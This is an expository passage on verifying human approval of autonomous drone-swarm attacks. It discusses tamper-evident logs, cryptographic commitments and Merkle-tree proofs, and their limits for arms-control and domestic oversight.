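Inspectors cannot tell whether a person approves a swarm's targets by counting drones, as they count weapons under some nuclear treaties. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval in one mode and choose its own target in another, and switching modes may only require changing a software setting. Inspecting a drone would therefore reveal little about which mode it will use on a later mission.

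In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed a way to verify individual attacks afterwards. An army would keep a record of what the operator saw and did, and promptly send an international body a short code calculated from that record. The code would reveal nothing about the attack. If someone later accused the army of letting a machine choose the target, it could open the record to investigators, who would recalculate the code to check that nobody had changed the record since.

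This extends the use of the tamper-evident logs that Longo discusses to people outside the army. The army could prove to them that one entry was genuine without revealing the others. Using a standard method in cryptography, it would arrange the codes in a tree, with each code calculated from the two below it. In a log with about a million entries, it would then have to reveal only that entry and 20 codes.

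Swarms make the scheme harder to use. Gubrud and Altmann wanted evidence of a human decision for each attack, but forty strikes by a swarm might all trace back to one approval given that morning. Investigators could confirm that the approval was genuine and still disagree about whether it was enough. They would also need records from several drones, including some destroyed in the attack. If an army could choose which entries to reveal, it could show the operator's approval and leave out a warning that arrived two seconds later, so investigators would need to be able to demand specific entries.

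The codes also cannot show that the army recorded events honestly, or force it to open the record. States that refuse a binding treaty are unlikely to accept an international body with the power to demand their mission logs. Domestic checks are more realistic in the near term. For example, a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector with security clearance could compare the review, the orders and the log. This would not satisfy a foreign victim who distrusts the whole state, but it would put the evidence before someone outside the chain of command.

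Some facts would help outsiders without helping an enemy much. A government could publish when it last reviewed a swarm and whether the review covered the group's behaviour, who may authorise an attack, whether the drones may choose targets that no person has seen, and what they do when they lose contact. The last two are more sensitive, because an enemy who knows that jamming stops the attacks has a reason to jam. A government could keep the exact timing secret and still state whether its drones may keep selecting new targets after losing contact.
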